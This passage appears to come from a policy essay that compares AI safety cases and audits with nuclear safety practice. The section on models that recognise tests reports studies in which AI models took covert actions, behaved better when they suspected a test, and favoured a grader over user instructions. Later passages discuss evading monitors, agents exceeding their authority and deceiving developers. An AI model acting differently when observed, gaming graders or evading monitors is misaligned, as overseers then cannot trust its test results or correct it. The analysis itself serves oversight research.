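Someone also has to choose the threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a 2025 AI Now Institute paper, object that AI companies have been deciding for themselves how much risk the public should bear. They cite Chauncey Starr, who thought that in a democracy the experts' role ends once they have measured the risk. The principle is sound, but the nuclear precedent fits it less neatly than they suggest. Analysts estimated risks for years before the NRC had safety goals. The NRC did adopt those goals before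 its rules for weighing small increases in risk, which would have made little sense without the goals.

OpenAI's capability thresholds would not settle how much evidence about a model's behaviour is enough for a regulator. The company would base them largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that different laboratories' values are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the values OpenAI has published. Even a perfect measure of capability would only help a regulator decide when to demand evidence about behaviour.

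A developer can already limit how much weight it gives propensity evidence, and OpenAI has started to. Nobody can use that evidence to permit a release at a stated level of risk until a public body sets the level and somebody finds evidence strong enough to show that the release meets it.

### Requirements for an auditor

A nuclear peer reviewer can cite a particular requirement that a model does not meet, but an AI auditor mostly has no such requirements to cite. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits of frontier developers, but without agreed technical requirements, an auditor can do little more than check whether a company followed its own policy. If that policy asks for 60 clean runs, a model that fails once in 30 runs on average can complete them by chance, and the company passes the audit.

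Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a way to start, borrowed from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. The developer would make specific safety claims, and outside evaluators would try to verify or falsify each one and publish the result. This gives the evaluators a definite question, but the developer could choose claims that are easy to defend, so the list of claims would have to become a requirement too. Apollo's four claims are a reasonable draft of that list.

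The rest of a standard could set fairly routine rules on how to count repeated runs of one scenario, whether to include runs in which the model's output mentioned being tested, how different a monitor must be from the model it monitors, and how large a change to a model requires new tests. These rules don't have to wait for a scientific breakthrough, since the first PRA standard also came out while specialists still disagreed about methods.

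Early standards could also do harm. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. They criticise most work on AI alignment safety cases because it starts from a finished model and argues that testers found nothing wrong with it. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made during development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. OpenAI's proposal to document safety during training partly meets this objection. Feakins and colleagues would probably still object that it covers one stage by itself, since they oppose splitting a safety case into separate parts for each stage.

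Audits against agreed requirements are therefore not possible yet, but the obstacle is mostly organisational. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are now gaining the experience needed to write a standard, though the companies would have to let them publish enough of it.

### Models that recognise a test

The crews at Halden knew they were in a simulator. An AI model may or may not detect that it is being tested, and its behaviour can change if it does.

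OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) presents the best-known figures, from joint work with Apollo. The researchers tested models for covert actions, such as hiding relevant information or quietly breaking a rule, then trained the models to read and reason about a set of principles against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised the tests. When the researchers varied this awareness, models took fewer covert actions if they suspected a test and more if they did not. Some of the roughly thirtyfold reduction may therefore be due to better behaviour under observation, though it is hard to say how much.

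A large sample of tests can provide much less evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour in that case is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. The developer might not know which 300 runs those are, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

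Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. Hacker Opus behaved worse when it knew it was being graded. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI also found that models can increasingly put a grader's preferences ahead of the user's instructions as reinforcement learning continues. Because a test can overstate one kind of misbehaviour and understate another, no single correction factor will turn a test rate into a rate for real use.

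Developers have partial remedies. OpenAI's guidelines tell them to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further work. They also keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that training does not teach it to write reasoning that scores well. This protects the evidence for Apollo's fourth claim, that monitors would detect subversive reasoning, unless a model can plan without writing the plan down.

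Real work inside the company may be a better source of data. OpenAI monitors all internal use in which a model has access to tools, so it could divide the number of alarms by the number of tasks. If its monitors found four serious violations in a million tasks and caught 80 percent of those that occurred, the true rate would be about five in a million. This calculation requires an estimate of the share of violations that the monitors catch, and METR's planned test of the monitors could help to provide one. If a model deliberately avoided the monitors, its violations would be missing from both the alarm count and that estimate.

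Realistic testing is therefore partly under way for ordinary misbehaviour. For deliberate subversion, it is blocked until researchers either build tests that a model does not recognise as tests or show that recognising a test does not change its behaviour.

### Disputes over the precedent

Supporters of propensity evidence can argue that the alternatives are getting weaker. Inability claims stop holding as models improve, and the Hugging Face attack damaged confidence in containment. Developers who decline to estimate how their models tend to behave will still release them, relying on an unstated assumption instead. Apollo goes further by treating claims about subversion as a condition of safe development. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

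Khlaaf and Myers West reply that AI companies have taken terms such as "safety case" from engineering and made them meaningless. They also point out that AI systems fail unpredictably and in ways distinctly unlike humans, and they reject average human performance as a safety standard. The way AI systems fail is a good argument against borrowing error rates, performance shaping factors or diagnosis curves from reactor operators, but a weaker one against borrowing procedures such as outside review, which do not depend on how errors arise.

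Feakins and colleagues make a more sympathetic version of the complaint. They argue that if developers justify safety cases by the record of safety cases in other industries, they have to use the methods that earned that record. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, while the NRC relied on design rules and risk models instead. A developer that appeals to "nuclear" practice in general may be claiming support from both traditions without following either.

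Some AI safety researchers object that engineers in those industries deal mainly with unintended failures. Engineers can understand and test each of an aircraft's huge number of parts, whereas an AI system may consist of a few tools and one model that nobody understands, and the model may work against the people testing it. Others answer that this describes the current state of alignment research, not a permanent limit, and that it is useful to know when a strong safety case can't be made.

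Human reliability analysis leaves out sabotage, so the nuclear record supports the objection on one important point. But many propensity claims concern something closer to ordinary error, such as an agent that exceeds its authority because its training rewarded results, and most of the steps could be repeated for those claims. A claim that a model will not deceive its developers is about sabotage, and the way employers protect themselves against dishonest staff is probably a better guide to it than human reliability analysis.
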